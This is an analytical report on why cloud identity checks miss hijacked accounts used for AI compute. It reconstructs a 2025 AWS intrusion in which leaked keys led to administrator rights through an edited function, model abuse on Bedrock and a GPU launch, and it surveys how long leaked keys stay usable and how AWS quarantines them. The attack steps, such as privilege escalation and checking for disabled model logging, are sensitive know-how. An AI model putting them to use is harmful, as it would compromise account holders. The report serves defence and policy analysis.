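# Compromised cloud accounts and the limits of identity checks on AI compute

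## What an identity check at a cloud provider establishes

A cloud provider rents out computing over the internet. Its customer, the account holder, signs up, agrees to pay, and can then start machines in the provider's data centres within minutes. Much AI development relies on these services. Developers rent GPU instances, which are virtual machines with graphics processors (the chips used to train and run AI models), or they pay the provider to run a finished model for them. An account is compromised when someone can act in it without the holder's permission, even if the holder still has control.

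Compromised accounts matter to AI policy because cloud providers seem like a convenient place to check who is using AI compute. A government that wants to know who is training a powerful model, or to keep some buyers away from advanced chips, can order providers to find out who their customers are. These identity checks identify the account holder, who may not be the person who started a particular job.

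### From a person to a job

A person or company opens an account. The account contains principals, which are the users, roles and programs that the provider's systems recognise as actors. A principal acts by presenting a credential, such as a password or an access key (a long string that lets software act without anyone logging in). If the provider's software accepts the credential and the principal has permission to run a job, the job starts.

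Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, checks identities and permissions through a system called Identity and Access Management (IAM). AWS's *How IAM works* describes the steps. A person or program submits credentials, and IAM matches them to a principal that the account trusts. When the principal asks to do something, such as launch a virtual machine, IAM looks up the policies that apply to the request. IAM refuses requests by default, so at least one policy has to allow the request, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. The exception is the root user, the login that comes with the account, whose requests IAM generally allows.

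The type of principal called an "IAM user" is not necessarily a person. AWS's *IAM users* defines it as an entity inside the account, consisting of a name and credentials, that can represent a person or an application. The customer creates the user and chooses its name. AWS advises against putting personal information in the name, because names appear in resource identifiers. The user needs no payment method of its own because its activity is billed to the account, so AWS has no commercial reason to ask who the user is. A role is even less closely tied to one person, since it is a set of permissions that a user or program takes on temporarily.

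Credentials differ mainly in how long they last. Temporary ones expire, and AWS customers can set them to last from a few minutes to several hours. A long-term access key works until somebody revokes it. AWS's *Secure access keys* states that anyone who has the keys has the same access as their owner.

An identity check verifies the link between a legal person and a cloud account. The customer is responsible for everything within the account, including creating principals, issuing credentials and setting permissions.

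### Proofing, authentication and authorisation

Discussions of "verifying users" tend to conflate three operations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes. Its current guidance is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), the first major revision since 2017. NIST wrote it chiefly for US government services, but private firms may adopt it.

Identity proofing asks who someone is. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as collecting, validating and verifying information about a person in order to gain assurance in the identity they claim. In practice, as NIST's *Digital Identity Model* lays it out, a service asks for documents and personal details, uses them to single out one individual, and checks that they are genuine and accurate. It also has to confirm that the applicant is their true owner, since a real passport proves little in the wrong hands. Only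 then does the service open an account and register "authenticators" to it. That is NIST's word for passwords, keys and the like, which cloud companies call credentials. (NIST keeps "credential" for the issuer's record that ties an identity to its authenticators.)

Authentication checks whether someone holds the right credential. Under NIST's definition, a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator to demonstrate that they are the account's subscriber. That the claimant is the subscriber is an inference from possession, and it is sound only while nobody else has the authenticator. NIST makes subscribers responsible for guarding their authenticators against theft, and says that an attacker with a long-term secret can impersonate the subscriber until someone resets it.

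Authorisation determines whether a credential may be used for a particular action. In a cloud account, software checks this against the customer's policies, without consulting a passport or company register. Customers may not treat starting a machine as a sensitive action. One example policy from AWS lets a user start and stop instances freely and requires a second login factor only to terminate them. That requirement is meant to prevent destruction, which a hijacker who wants free computing has no wish to cause.

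A thief with a copied key therefore never meets identity proofing, passes authentication, and receives whatever authorisation the key's principal has.

NIST's scheme fits cloud computing only loosely. The guidelines use "person" to mean a natural person, which leaves out corporate customers. According to NIST's *Introduction*, they also do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access on someone's behalf to application programming interfaces (the channels through which software sends instructions to a service). A script that uses an access key to start GPU instances overnight more or less fits that description. The three concepts carry over well enough, but NIST did not write the graded levels of assurance attached to them with such a script in mind.

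### What the provider's logs contain

CloudTrail is AWS's log of activity in an account. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, each entry describes the requester by the type of IAM identity and the credentials used. The documentation's sample entry, for a user named Alice, contains the identity type, an internal ID, the account number, her user name and a field for her access key ID. All of these fields would be the same if someone else used Alice's key.

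Log entries can also include the network address a request came from and the name of the software that sent it, so a hijacker working from an unfamiliar place may stand out. But this is circumstantial evidence about a machine, and many legitimate staff also connect from unfamiliar places when they travel.

Roles make it harder still to tell who acted, because the log entry then gives the name of the role and of a session. The customer's administrator can partly fix this by requiring people to specify an identity when they take on a role. AWS then logs that "source identity" with each action, even when one role is used to take on another. This record is useful, particularly to a customer investigating an incident. But it leads back to an IAM user, another role, or a login at an outside identity service, and someone may have copied the credential for any of these. Where staff sign in through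 their employer's identity system, AWS relies on that system to authenticate them, and the employer keeps the list that matches logins to people.

### Customer identification and knowing your customer

The policy debate takes its vocabulary from banking. Kelly and Saade (2025) trace that vocabulary in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. (IaaS, infrastructure as a service, is rented computing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software.) The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to requirements that banks monitor clients for money laundering. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act added a defined term, "customer identification program" (CIP).

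A customer identification program (CIP) collects and verifies identity, mainly when an account opens. Know your customer (KYC) is the larger framework, which includes identification and adds due diligence, meaning the provider assesses the risk a customer poses and manages it for as long as the account lasts. People often use the terms interchangeably, which is a mistake for hijacked accounts because the CIP checks are usually complete by the time someone steals a key. KYC at least gives the provider a reason to keep checking the account. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers used the narrower term, CIP.

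Even at sign-up, the usual check falls short of full identity verification. Providers told Kelly and Saade that they check the applicant's network address, location, email domain, company details and payment information for inconsistencies. If they find any, they may ask the applicant to turn off a virtual private network, which hides where a connection comes from, or, at some providers, to show government identification on camera. They rarely have an outside firm carry out full verification. Many account holders have therefore probably never completed identity proofing as NIST defines it.

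After sign-up, providers run systems that look for unusual behaviour, which Kelly and Saade say are meant to catch account takeovers as well as abusive customers. But they advise looking hardest at new accounts, long-idle accounts and accounts that resemble known abusers, and a busy three-year-old corporate account is none of these. Kelly and Saade also call it low-risk to sign up existing trusted customers for further services, because the provider already has their identifying details, payment history and past behaviour on file, but someone who hijacks such an account inherits that whole record.

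Microsoft paid for part of this work, and most of the working group came from cloud providers, which would bear the cost of any identification rule. The group's view that a CIP would be expensive and do little therefore deserves less weight, but the distinction between CIP and KYC doesn't depend on that view.

### How the chain breaks

The obvious way to take over an account is to steal its credentials. AWS notes that its shared credentials file stores keys in plain text, so an infostealer (malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys) only has to read the file. Attackers can also steal a session token, which the user's software presents after login to show that the user has already logged in. Anyone who copies the token can skip the login, including any second factor, until the session ends.

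A developer can leak a key without any attack, by writing it into code to get a program working and then publishing the code. AWS tells customers not to embed keys in code, which suggests that some do. The key still works for the program it belongs to, so the firm may not notice the leak.

There is less evidence about access that is sold or lent. If an employee sells a key without the employer's knowledge, the account is compromised just as it would be after a theft. If the account holder willingly hands over access, this isn't strictly speaking a compromise, but the provider knows no more about who is using the account than it would after a theft. The closest case in Kelly and Saade is the "strawman" subscriber, a US person who fronts for a foreign user. This may be the worst case for AI oversight, because a holder who willingly shares access has good reason to keep quiet, whereas a theft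 victim eventually sees the bill and complains.

In a fake sign-up, by contrast, someone opens a new account under a false or stolen identity, often planning to use it briefly and abandon it before anyone investigates. Because the deception happens during the identity check, a better check catches more fake sign-ups. The provider can examine the identity document and see whether the address and payment card match it. The check can still fail, and Kelly and Saade warn that AI-generated documents, faces and voices are making failure more likely.

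When an account is hijacked, the provider has already verified its real holder correctly from genuine papers, perhaps years ago. A stricter check would produce the same result, and could even make things somewhat worse. The Institute for Security and Technology told the Commerce Department that identification rules may push bad actors towards strawmen and fake US personas. The same pressure would presumably also make stolen accounts in good standing more attractive.

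### A firm with 40 staff and one leaked key

A hypothetical firm with 40 employees has an account at a cloud provider. The provider has verified the firm thoroughly, checking its registration and the passport of the one employee who signed up. The account has 40 users for the staff and 15 more for service programs that run tasks such as backups and tests. Each program has its own access key, and one of these keys is in a public file. This example leaves out the root user, whose credentials the firm has secured, and the provider's quota, which limits how much of a resource one account may run at once.

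If the firm has never restricted permissions, all 55 principals can start a GPU instance. The people who can do so are the 40 employees and an unknown number of others who have found the file. A more careful firm might give that permission to only six employees and two programs. Whether someone with a leaked key could start an instance would then depend on which key it was.

| | No restrictions | Restricted; leaked key can start GPU instances | Restricted; leaked key cannot |
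|---|---|---|---|
| Principals able to start a GPU instance | 55 | 8 | 8 |
| Employees able to, through their own logins | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Outsiders able to | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the file | None |
| Legal persons the provider has identified as customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Employees the provider has identified | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "None" applies only if the leaked key's principal cannot create users or change permissions. Otherwise, an outsider can use the key to create a new principal that is allowed to start GPU instances.

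The numbers in the upper rows of the table depend on the firm's own decisions about permissions, not on the identity check. If the provider examined the passports of all 40 employees, which is much more than any check described above involves, the number in the bottom row would rise from 1 to 40. But if a stranger then used the leaked key to start a machine, the log entry would contain the backup program's name rather than an employee's.

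## The November 2025 AWS intrusion: stolen keys used to start an eight-GPU machine

On November 28, 2025, a hijacker copied working keys to an AWS account from public storage and, less than two hours later, was running a rented machine with eight GPUs in that account. The only first-hand description comes from Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstruct the intrusion from the account's CloudTrail log and count the time from the theft of the keys.

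### From a leaked key to administrator rights

The keys were in storage folders that the account holder had left open to the public. The folders held reference material for AI models, and the hijacker was searching for names like theirs, which are typical of AI tools. These keys probably did not belong to a person, like the backup program's key in the hypothetical firm. Brucato and Clark think the account holder had created the keys' IAM user to automate its work with hosted AI models. That user could read widely across the account, edit the code of small programs, and make limited use of AI models.

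The hijacker began by listing what the account contained, then tried to take on roles whose names suggested high privileges. AWS's software refused some of these requests and granted others. Brucato and Clark report in their main text that the first attempts on the roles "sysadmin" and "netadmin" failed, but in their timeline they report that these attempts succeeded. Either way, the hijacker still lacked administrator rights.

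The hijacker gained administrator permissions through a small program already in the account, which ran with those permissions and could be edited with the stolen keys. Eight minutes after the theft, the hijacker replaced the program's code so that it would issue a new key for one of the firm's administrators. The first version targeted a user called "adminGH", who was not an administrator, so the hijacker revised the code until it issued a key for a user who was. Eleven minutes after the theft, the hijacker used that key to create another user, "backdoor-admin", with full control of the account.

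Nothing in Brucato and Clark's description of the permissions held by the stolen key's user suggests that it could start a GPU instance directly, so a firm that counted the principals allowed to start one would probably have left that user out. However, the user could edit a program that had more rights than it did.

AWS's software approved these steps because the firm's own settings allowed them. In a statement quoted in Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, AWS blamed misconfigured storage and said its services "operated as designed throughout the incident described".

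### Nineteen principals

Brucato and Clark count 19 principals in the attack by adding 14 role sessions to five users. The sessions involved only six roles, so a stricter count would be 11 users and roles. All the users except backdoor-admin already existed, and the hijacker took over those four by creating new keys for them. One of the four had a name suggesting that it connected the account to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

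Using so many principals made the hijacker harder to trace and to evict, since overlooking even one would have left a way back in. The hijacker also used a tool that changed the network address with each request. Sysdig lists 18 addresses and labels 14 as belonging to virtual private networks. Anyone sorting the log by user or by address would therefore have found the intrusion split among many users or addresses.

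The role session names were more revealing, and included "explore", "escalation", "pwned" and "claude-session". But the hijacker chose them, and could just as easily have copied names the firm's staff used.

The account was one of several under a parent organisation. The hijacker tried to get into other accounts, including the parent's, but Brucato and Clark report no success.

### Hosted models and a marketplace agreement

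About 58 minutes into the intrusion, the hijacker started using Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running finished AI models from various developers. Sysdig calls this LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run hosted models at the account holder's expense.

Before running any model, the hijacker checked whether the firm had switched on Bedrock's optional log of model requests, and found that it was off. Over the next 53 minutes, the hijacker made 13 calls to at least nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Amazon's image generator. So few calls across so many models look more like a test of what the account could reach than serious use.

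Although this log was off, CloudTrail still recorded that the model calls took place, which is how Brucato and Clark could count them. The content of the calls is presumably missing, so nobody can check what the hijacker used the models for. Underhill (2026), in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, overstates what the setting hides by writing that the model use probably went undetected because the log was off.

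To use some of the Claude models, the customer first had to accept an agreement through AWS Marketplace, where other companies sell products to AWS customers. The hijacker accepted it from inside the account. AWS's records would then show that the account holder had agreed to the terms, even if nobody at the firm had seen them. A provider that relies on customers' promises about how they will use a model would have found a valid acceptance on file.

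The hijacker also stored files for setting up a web address that would give new Bedrock credentials to any visitor, with no login. This would have suited someone who wanted to share or sell access, and there is an established trade in stolen access to models. But the account never contained the user whose credentials the address was meant to issue, so Brucato and Clark conclude that the hijacker lost access before deploying it.

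### Five failures and a five-minute run

At one hour and 42 minutes, the hijacker turned to GPUs. Acting as backdoor-admin, they tried five times to start a p5.48xlarge, a machine type with Nvidia H100 chips, under the name "stevan-gpu-monster". Each attempt failed with an "insufficient capacity" error.

According to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors*, this error means that AWS does not have enough machines free at that location. An account that has used up its quota gets a different message, which AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InstanceLimitExceeded errors* describes. So the hijacker failed to get the more powerful machine because other customers were using them all. The account would apparently have got one if it had been free.

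The hijacker then asked for a p4d.24xlarge, an older type with eight Nvidia A100 chips, and it started.

The account's GPU quota should have been an obstacle. AWS counts GPU quotas in virtual processors, and the p4d.24xlarge has 96 of them, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P4 Instances*. The default quota for this family is zero, according to the European edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. If the same default applied to this account, its quota had already been raised. AWS raises quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows, and customers can also apply for more. Answering the question *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests* on AWS's support forum, a user says that AWS reviews large requests and may ask what the machines are for.

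Brucato and Clark don't mention the hijacker requesting a GPU quota. The account most likely already had one, so any reason for needing it would have come from the account holder, not the hijacker.

The hijacker shut the machine down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark put its price at $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 a month, but that is probably out of date. Millman's *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning* reported $32.77 as the launch price, and AWS cut it by 33% from June 2025, according to its *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025). The price-tracking site Vantage lists $21.96 an hour on its page *p4d.24xlarge*, which would come to about $15,800 a month.

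AWS bills by the second, so the five minutes cost $1.83 at the newer price or $2.73 at the older one, a charge few firms would question.

### The training script and the notebook

One file the hijacker left in the firm's storage was a script for starting a p4d.24xlarge and setting it up to train an AI model. The script would install Nvidia's software and the usual training libraries, download a training program from the code-sharing site GitHub, load a saved model if there was one, and begin training a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

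The training would have failed because the GitHub address, which uses Anthropic's name, leads to a repository that does not exist. The script also sets the training to make 100 passes over the data, but the part that Brucato and Clark print does not supply any data.

They infer that an AI wrote the script. Their best evidence is the invented address, which they regard as a hallucination, a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. They also point to the neat comments and thorough error handling in the hijacker's other code, and to how quickly it appeared. A person could have prepared most of that code in advance, but it named particular users in this account, so a person or an AI must have adapted it during the intrusion.

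Brucato and Clark also cite the hijacker's attempts to enter accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321 as a sign that a language model was involved. The first number is a standard placeholder in AWS's examples, so it could just as easily have come from a tutorial. The comments were in Serbian, which they take as a hint about the hijacker's origin, but a model will write comments in whatever language the user requests.

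The hijacker seems likely to have had help from an AI. Brucato and Clark also suggest that language models made decisions during the attack, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The speed matters either way, because staff at AWS or the firm would have had eight minutes to notice the first stage.

The script's most serious feature was a notebook, a program for writing and running code on a machine through a web browser. The script would have made the notebook reachable from the public internet and saved its address. Revoking a stolen key stops its holder from sending instructions to AWS, but the notebook runs on the rented machine and does not require AWS credentials. Anyone able to open it could have kept using the eight GPUs until somebody shut down the machine. The training program was missing, but they could have uploaded another.

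Brucato and Clark do not say that this script ran on the machine the hijacker started, and two details give reason to doubt it. The script refers to a login key called "claude-training-key", but the hijacker had created one called "stevan-gpu-key". The script was also written to start a machine through one of the account's small programs, whereas in the timeline backdoor-admin launched the machine. The script may have been a plan for later or a discarded draft.

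### How much AI training one machine can do

NVIDIA rates an A100 at 312 trillion arithmetic operations a second at the 16-bit precision that the script specifies, so eight of them have a combined peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training runs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed 40% of peak, this machine would do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Researchers call each operation a FLOP and measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

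A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Training a 12-billion-parameter model from scratch might use 240 billion tokens, which is 20 for each parameter. That comes to:

6 × 12 billion × 240 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

Fine-tuning takes much less compute because it starts with a trained model and trains it further on less text. With 100 million tokens, the same formula gives 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

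| Use of one p4d.24xlarge | FLOP | Time | Cost at $21.96 an hour | Cost at $32.77 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run, if fully used | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 minutes | $1.83 | $2.73 |
| One day | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 24 hours | $527 | $786 |
| Fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter model | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 hours | $44 | $66 |
| Training that model from scratch | 1.7 × 10²² | 200 days | $105,000 | $157,000 |

These times depend on the 40% assumption. At 30% of peak, training from scratch would take 267 days and fine-tuning 2.7 hours; at 50%, they would take 160 days and 1.6 hours. The script also turns on a setting that saves memory by repeating some calculations, which would probably add to the time. The machine's GPUs should have had enough memory, since they have 320 GB and training at this precision typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 192 GB for this model.

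Training the model from scratch on one hijacked machine is therefore of little concern. It would take more than six months, during which nobody could notice a six-figure bill, and would still fall short of the compute thresholds in the main legal proposals. The actual run could have supplied less than one part in 50,000 of the compute needed. In principle, a hijacker could finish in a day with 200 such machines if they worked together perfectly, but the account would need a quota of 19,200 virtual processors and AWS would need to have the machines free.

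The hijacker had administrator rights after 11 minutes and lost access after an hour and 51 minutes. A machine started as soon as the hijacker had those rights would have had 100 minutes, enough to fine-tune the model on about 83 million tokens. The hijacker spent most of that time on other things, which is, as far as anyone can tell, why no fine-tuning happened. With a working notebook, the job could also have continued after the keys stopped working.

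### What remains unknown

Brucato and Clark say they do not know what the GPUs were for, and suggest either training a model or reselling access to the machine. The script's training settings favour the first explanation. But the training part could not have worked, and the notebook probably could. A notebook with eight GPUs is roughly what a reseller would offer. The hijacker may also have wanted to find out what the account allowed before deciding how to use it.

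It is also unclear why the run ended after five minutes. Brucato and Clark write that the hijacker shut the machine down for reasons they cannot explain. By their timeline, this was about four minutes before the hijacker lost access to the account, and they do not say who ended that access. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026), which relies on Brucato and Clark, implies instead that detection cut the run short.

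It is also unclear whether the account belonged to a real victim. Security companies often set up decoy accounts and deliberately leak the keys to study thieves. This account's parent organisation and apparent link to Azure make it look like a working business's, and Brucato and Clark refer throughout to a victim organisation. But they do not name the customer or explain how Sysdig came to see the account's log, and they describe the leaked keys as test credentials. If the account was a decoy, the log would still be a record of what the hijacker did, but Sysdig would have chosen the permissions and the GPU quota, so the case would be weaker evidence about how real firms set up their accounts.

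Hackread, Security Boulevard and Underhill all take their accounts of the incident from Sysdig, so they don't independently confirm it. Hackread also wrongly attributes the monthly cost to "stevan-gpu-monster", the machine that never started. AWS's statement refers to what "the report describes" without confirming the details. Sysdig's report lists the rules in its own product that would have detected the attack, so the company benefits from making such attacks seem fast and sophisticated. The sequence of events is probably reliable because it comes from a log, but nobody outside Sysdig has published a check of it.

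### What the customer record would have contained

AWS has published nothing about its file on this customer, so we assume it held the usual information: a verified company name, contact details, a payment method and a billing history. The table compares this assumed file with the activity log at each stage of the intrusion.

| Time since theft | What the hijacker did | What the activity log would contain | What the customer record would contain |
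|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:06 | Used the stolen keys to explore the account | The name of the firm's IAM user | The firm's details |
| 0:06 | Took on existing roles | Role names, with session names the hijacker chose | The firm's details, unchanged |
| 0:08–0:11 | Gained administrator rights and created a user | A new key for a real administrator, then "backdoor-admin" | The firm's details, unchanged |
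| 0:58–1:51 | Ran hosted models | The model calls and the acceptance of an agreement | The firm's details, plus an agreement in its name |
| 1:42 | Started the GPU machine | A launch by backdoor-admin | The firm's details, plus a charge of $2 or $3 |

The agreement and the charges would have been the only new entries in the customer record, and both would have looked like the firm's own business. Because the account belonged to a larger organisation, the record may even have named the parent company, which was even further removed from whoever was using the keys. The activity log contained far more grounds for suspicion, above all that a new administrator called "backdoor-admin" started GPU machines an hour and a half after it was created. Somebody at the firm could have recognised that user as an intruder, but AWS would have had to ask the firm.

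If the hijacker had left the machine running with a working notebook, the log would not have shown what ran on the GPUs, because CloudTrail records requests to AWS and not code typed into a notebook. After the firm revoked the keys, that work could have continued without adding log entries, and AWS would have kept billing the firm for the machine.

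## Access keys leaked in public code, and what providers do when they find them

The keys in the November 2025 intrusion came from a storage folder that the firm had left open to the public. Developers also leak keys by leaving them in code they post on GitHub. The code is stored in repositories, which are collections of files with a record of every change, and anyone can read the public ones. Providers can search this public code for their customers' keys, as thieves can, so they sometimes learn an account is at risk before its holder does.

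### How keys get into public code

In 2019, a developer taught a workshop on AWS and gave the participants temporary keys to his account. To save time, he had the keys written directly into one of the shared files, and a participant later published a copy of the files, including the keys, on GitHub. *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (adamj.eu, 2019) recounts that AWS phoned the developer within minutes, but he was in a conference talk and didn't answer. The participant who leaked the keys was neither the account holder nor a thief, and AWS probably had no record of that person.

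Deleting a key from a file does little good, because the repository keeps older versions. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* covers 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two competitors of GitHub. Most developers who tried to fix a leak there overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, none of which revokes the key.

AI software has created new places where keys can leak. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect language models to other programs, and its settings files often contain the keys for those programs. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that such files on GitHub exposed 24,008 different secrets in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when the company tested them. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, partly blames official setup guides with instructions to write the key straight into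 the file.

GitGuardian also examined commits (saved sets of changes) made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In 2025, 3.2% of them contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But for much of the year, the Claude Code commits were about twice as long as other commits, which may explain a good part of the gap. By December, the leak rates were about equal.

### How many leaked keys still work

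GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. These include passwords and certificates as well as access keys. About 1.28 million were for AI services, an 81% rise, and 113,000 of those were keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GitHub blocks some recognisable keys before they become public, but its filter takes time to cover keys from new companies.

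Some of the 81% may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. The total also isn't limited to working keys, because GitGuardian tests some types before counting them but accepts others on their format alone.

Many valid leaked keys keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that over 64% were still valid in January 2026.

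In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports a median age of five years for the working keys. The 768 keys in the title each gave full control of a company's account, and 526 belonged to the root user. The largest single source was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*.

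Truffle Security retested keys it had already confirmed as working, so neither survey gives the share of all leaked keys that work. But both suggest that account holders often fail to revoke a working key, even after it has been public for years.

### How quickly someone tries a leaked key

AWS's long-term access keys begin with the letters "AKIA", so a program can pick them out of millions of files. It can then test a key by asking AWS which account and user the key belongs to. Thieves run such scans. GitHub also runs one, for free, and reports the AWS keys it finds to AWS.

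Researchers leak decoy keys to measure how quickly thieves act. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this in 2023 while studying EleKtra-Leak, a campaign that used leaked keys to mine cryptocurrency. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes a broader test by the security company Clutch. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports a test that another security company, Entro, ran in early 2025. The newest reports of such tests are CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) and Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026).

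| Experiment | Where the researchers left AWS keys | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2023 | GitHub | Within 5 minutes |
| Clutch, 2024 | Code sites, software libraries and forums | Minutes on GitHub and Docker Hub; hours on the Python library PyPI |
| Entro, 2025 | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| CyberDesserts, May 2026 | Settings files on an exposed AI server | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
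| Codatus, June 2026 | 75 GitHub repositories, switched from private to public | 6 minutes at the earliest |

The CyberDesserts times are so short partly because they were measured from when someone read the key, not from when it became public. The sample is also tiny. In five of the six fast cases, one machine read the key and another used it, usually on a different network. The address in AWS's log would then lead to a machine that had never read the leaked file. CyberDesserts also notes that CloudTrail typically delivers its entries 5 to 15 minutes after a request, so a firm watching its own log would see nothing until the first use was over.

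Codatus's experiment helps explain what "first use" means. Codatus put a live key in each of 75 repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation accounted for 126 of these uses, and it only checked repeatedly that the keys worked. A scanner made another eight checks. The other five requests came from a single machine that began listing what was in the account. Of the 139 uses, 38 came after the repository had been made private again.

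Some of those who test leaked keys aren't thieves. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security-monitoring group, posted decoy keys on GitHub, almost all the attempts to use them came from one company. On the other hand, a decoy with few permissions gives a thief little reason to stay. Entro set up its keys so that they couldn't run any AI model, and still recorded hundreds of attempts to run one. These experiments are therefore good evidence that strangers find a key on GitHub within minutes, but much weaker evidence of how soon a hijacker would start a GPU instance with it.

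### What AWS does with a leaked key

AWS often detects a leaked key through GitHub's scan. It then opens a support case and emails the account holder. The customer record is useful here because AWS can look up whom to warn.

AWS also restricts the key by attaching a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine, first created in August 2020, to the key's IAM user. The policy explicitly denies a list of actions, which overrides any permission the firm has granted for them, but the key stays active. The holder still has to disable or delete it, according to an answer in AWS re:Post's *Resolve risk IAM quarantine in AWS Health Dashboard*.

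AWS says it aims to limit unauthorised charges without affecting the customer's existing resources. Its caution is understandable, because the same key may be in build systems, packaged software and several repositories. GitGuardian finds that firms often leave leaked keys in place because they fear breaking whatever depends on them. If AWS revoked the key, it could halt a customer's business even if nobody had exploited the leak.

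AWS's response time seems to vary widely. In Codatus's test, AWS applied its quarantine between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure, long after the first outsiders had reached the keys. FAUN.dev's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* summarises another test on GitHub in which AWS did so within minutes. Codatus leaked its keys by making private repositories public, and GitHub or AWS may handle that more slowly than new code in an already public repository. Codatus is also about to sell a service that warns customers when private repositories become public.

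AWS may not notice keys leaked on other sites. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, on ramimac.me, describes a test in which a key published on GitLab had drawn no reaction from GitLab or AWS after a week.

The quarantine can work when AWS applies it. Unit 42 found that it held back the EleKtra-Leak miner, and the researchers had to remove the quarantine policy to see what the miner would do next.

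### Permiso's decoy key

Until October 2024, the quarantine did not cover hosted models on Bedrock. The security company Permiso had seen hijackers run models in several clients' accounts, almost always after someone had exposed a key on GitHub. None of these clients had turned on Bedrock's log of model requests, so to find out what the hijackers wanted the models for, Permiso set up its own account with the log on and published a key to it. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes what happened next.

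| Date in 2024 | What hijackers did | What AWS did |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | Tried to use Bedrock within minutes of the leak | Found the key and warned Permiso |
| August 1 | Kept trying to use Bedrock | Quarantined the key, which left Bedrock open, and warned Permiso again |
| August 5 | One of them began making thousands of model calls | No new action |
| August 6 | Lost the use of Bedrock | Blocked Bedrock in the account |
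| October 2 | | Added five Bedrock actions to the quarantine |

Over two days, a hijacker made more than 75,000 successful calls, nearly all for a service that offered sexual role-play with AI characters. Some of the chats depicted child sexual abuse. AWS billed Permiso $3,500, mostly for these calls, according to Krebs on Security (2024), journalist Brian Krebs's site. That is less than five cents per call. Permiso's timeline shows that hijackers tried the key within minutes but that the heavy use began 41 days later, whereas Krebs writes that the chat service itself picked up the key within minutes.

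AWS told Krebs that the researchers had ignored basic security practice and "opted not to take action" after its warning. AWS has a point, because a firm that deleted the key on June 25 would have avoided nearly all of this. But many firms don't act on such warnings. After a study with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations whose private encryption keys had leaked, and fewer than 10% responded. AWS also took 37 days to quarantine a key it had found on the first day, and the quarantine did not stop the model calls.

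Permiso's experiment also tested a kind of customer check. Before an account could use certain models, AWS required a form with the organisation's name, website and reason for wanting access. Hijackers filled it in themselves, and those in Permiso's experiment often gave a Brazilian web address as the company's site. If AWS had compared the form with its customer record, it might have noticed that the two didn't match. But where the account holder had already completed the form, hijackers reused it, and AWS would have found no mismatch.

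The activity log contained a better clue, because several of the requests that hijackers made with the key, including the one that submits this form, normally come from a person using AWS's website. Permiso advises treating such requests as suspicious when they come from a long-term access key.

### What the quarantine blocks now

*AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) reports that the October 2024 update added about 29 actions to the policy. Besides Bedrock, the additions covered several lesser-known services that hijackers had used for mining. AWS last edited the current version in March 2026. A hijacker can no longer use a quarantined key to start a virtual machine, create a user or issue a new key. Calls to Bedrock's models also fail, including those through newer channels, because denying the basic action for running a model automatically blocks the other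 actions for running one, according to AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock*.

The current version also prevents a hijacker from editing the small programs in an account, as the November 2025 hijacker did to become an administrator. That step would have failed if AWS had found the keys in time and quarantined them under the current version.

The quarantine denies two actions in SageMaker, AWS's service for building and training models, but not the one that starts a training job. It should still block most of these jobs, because they need a role to run and the quarantine denies handing a role to a service.

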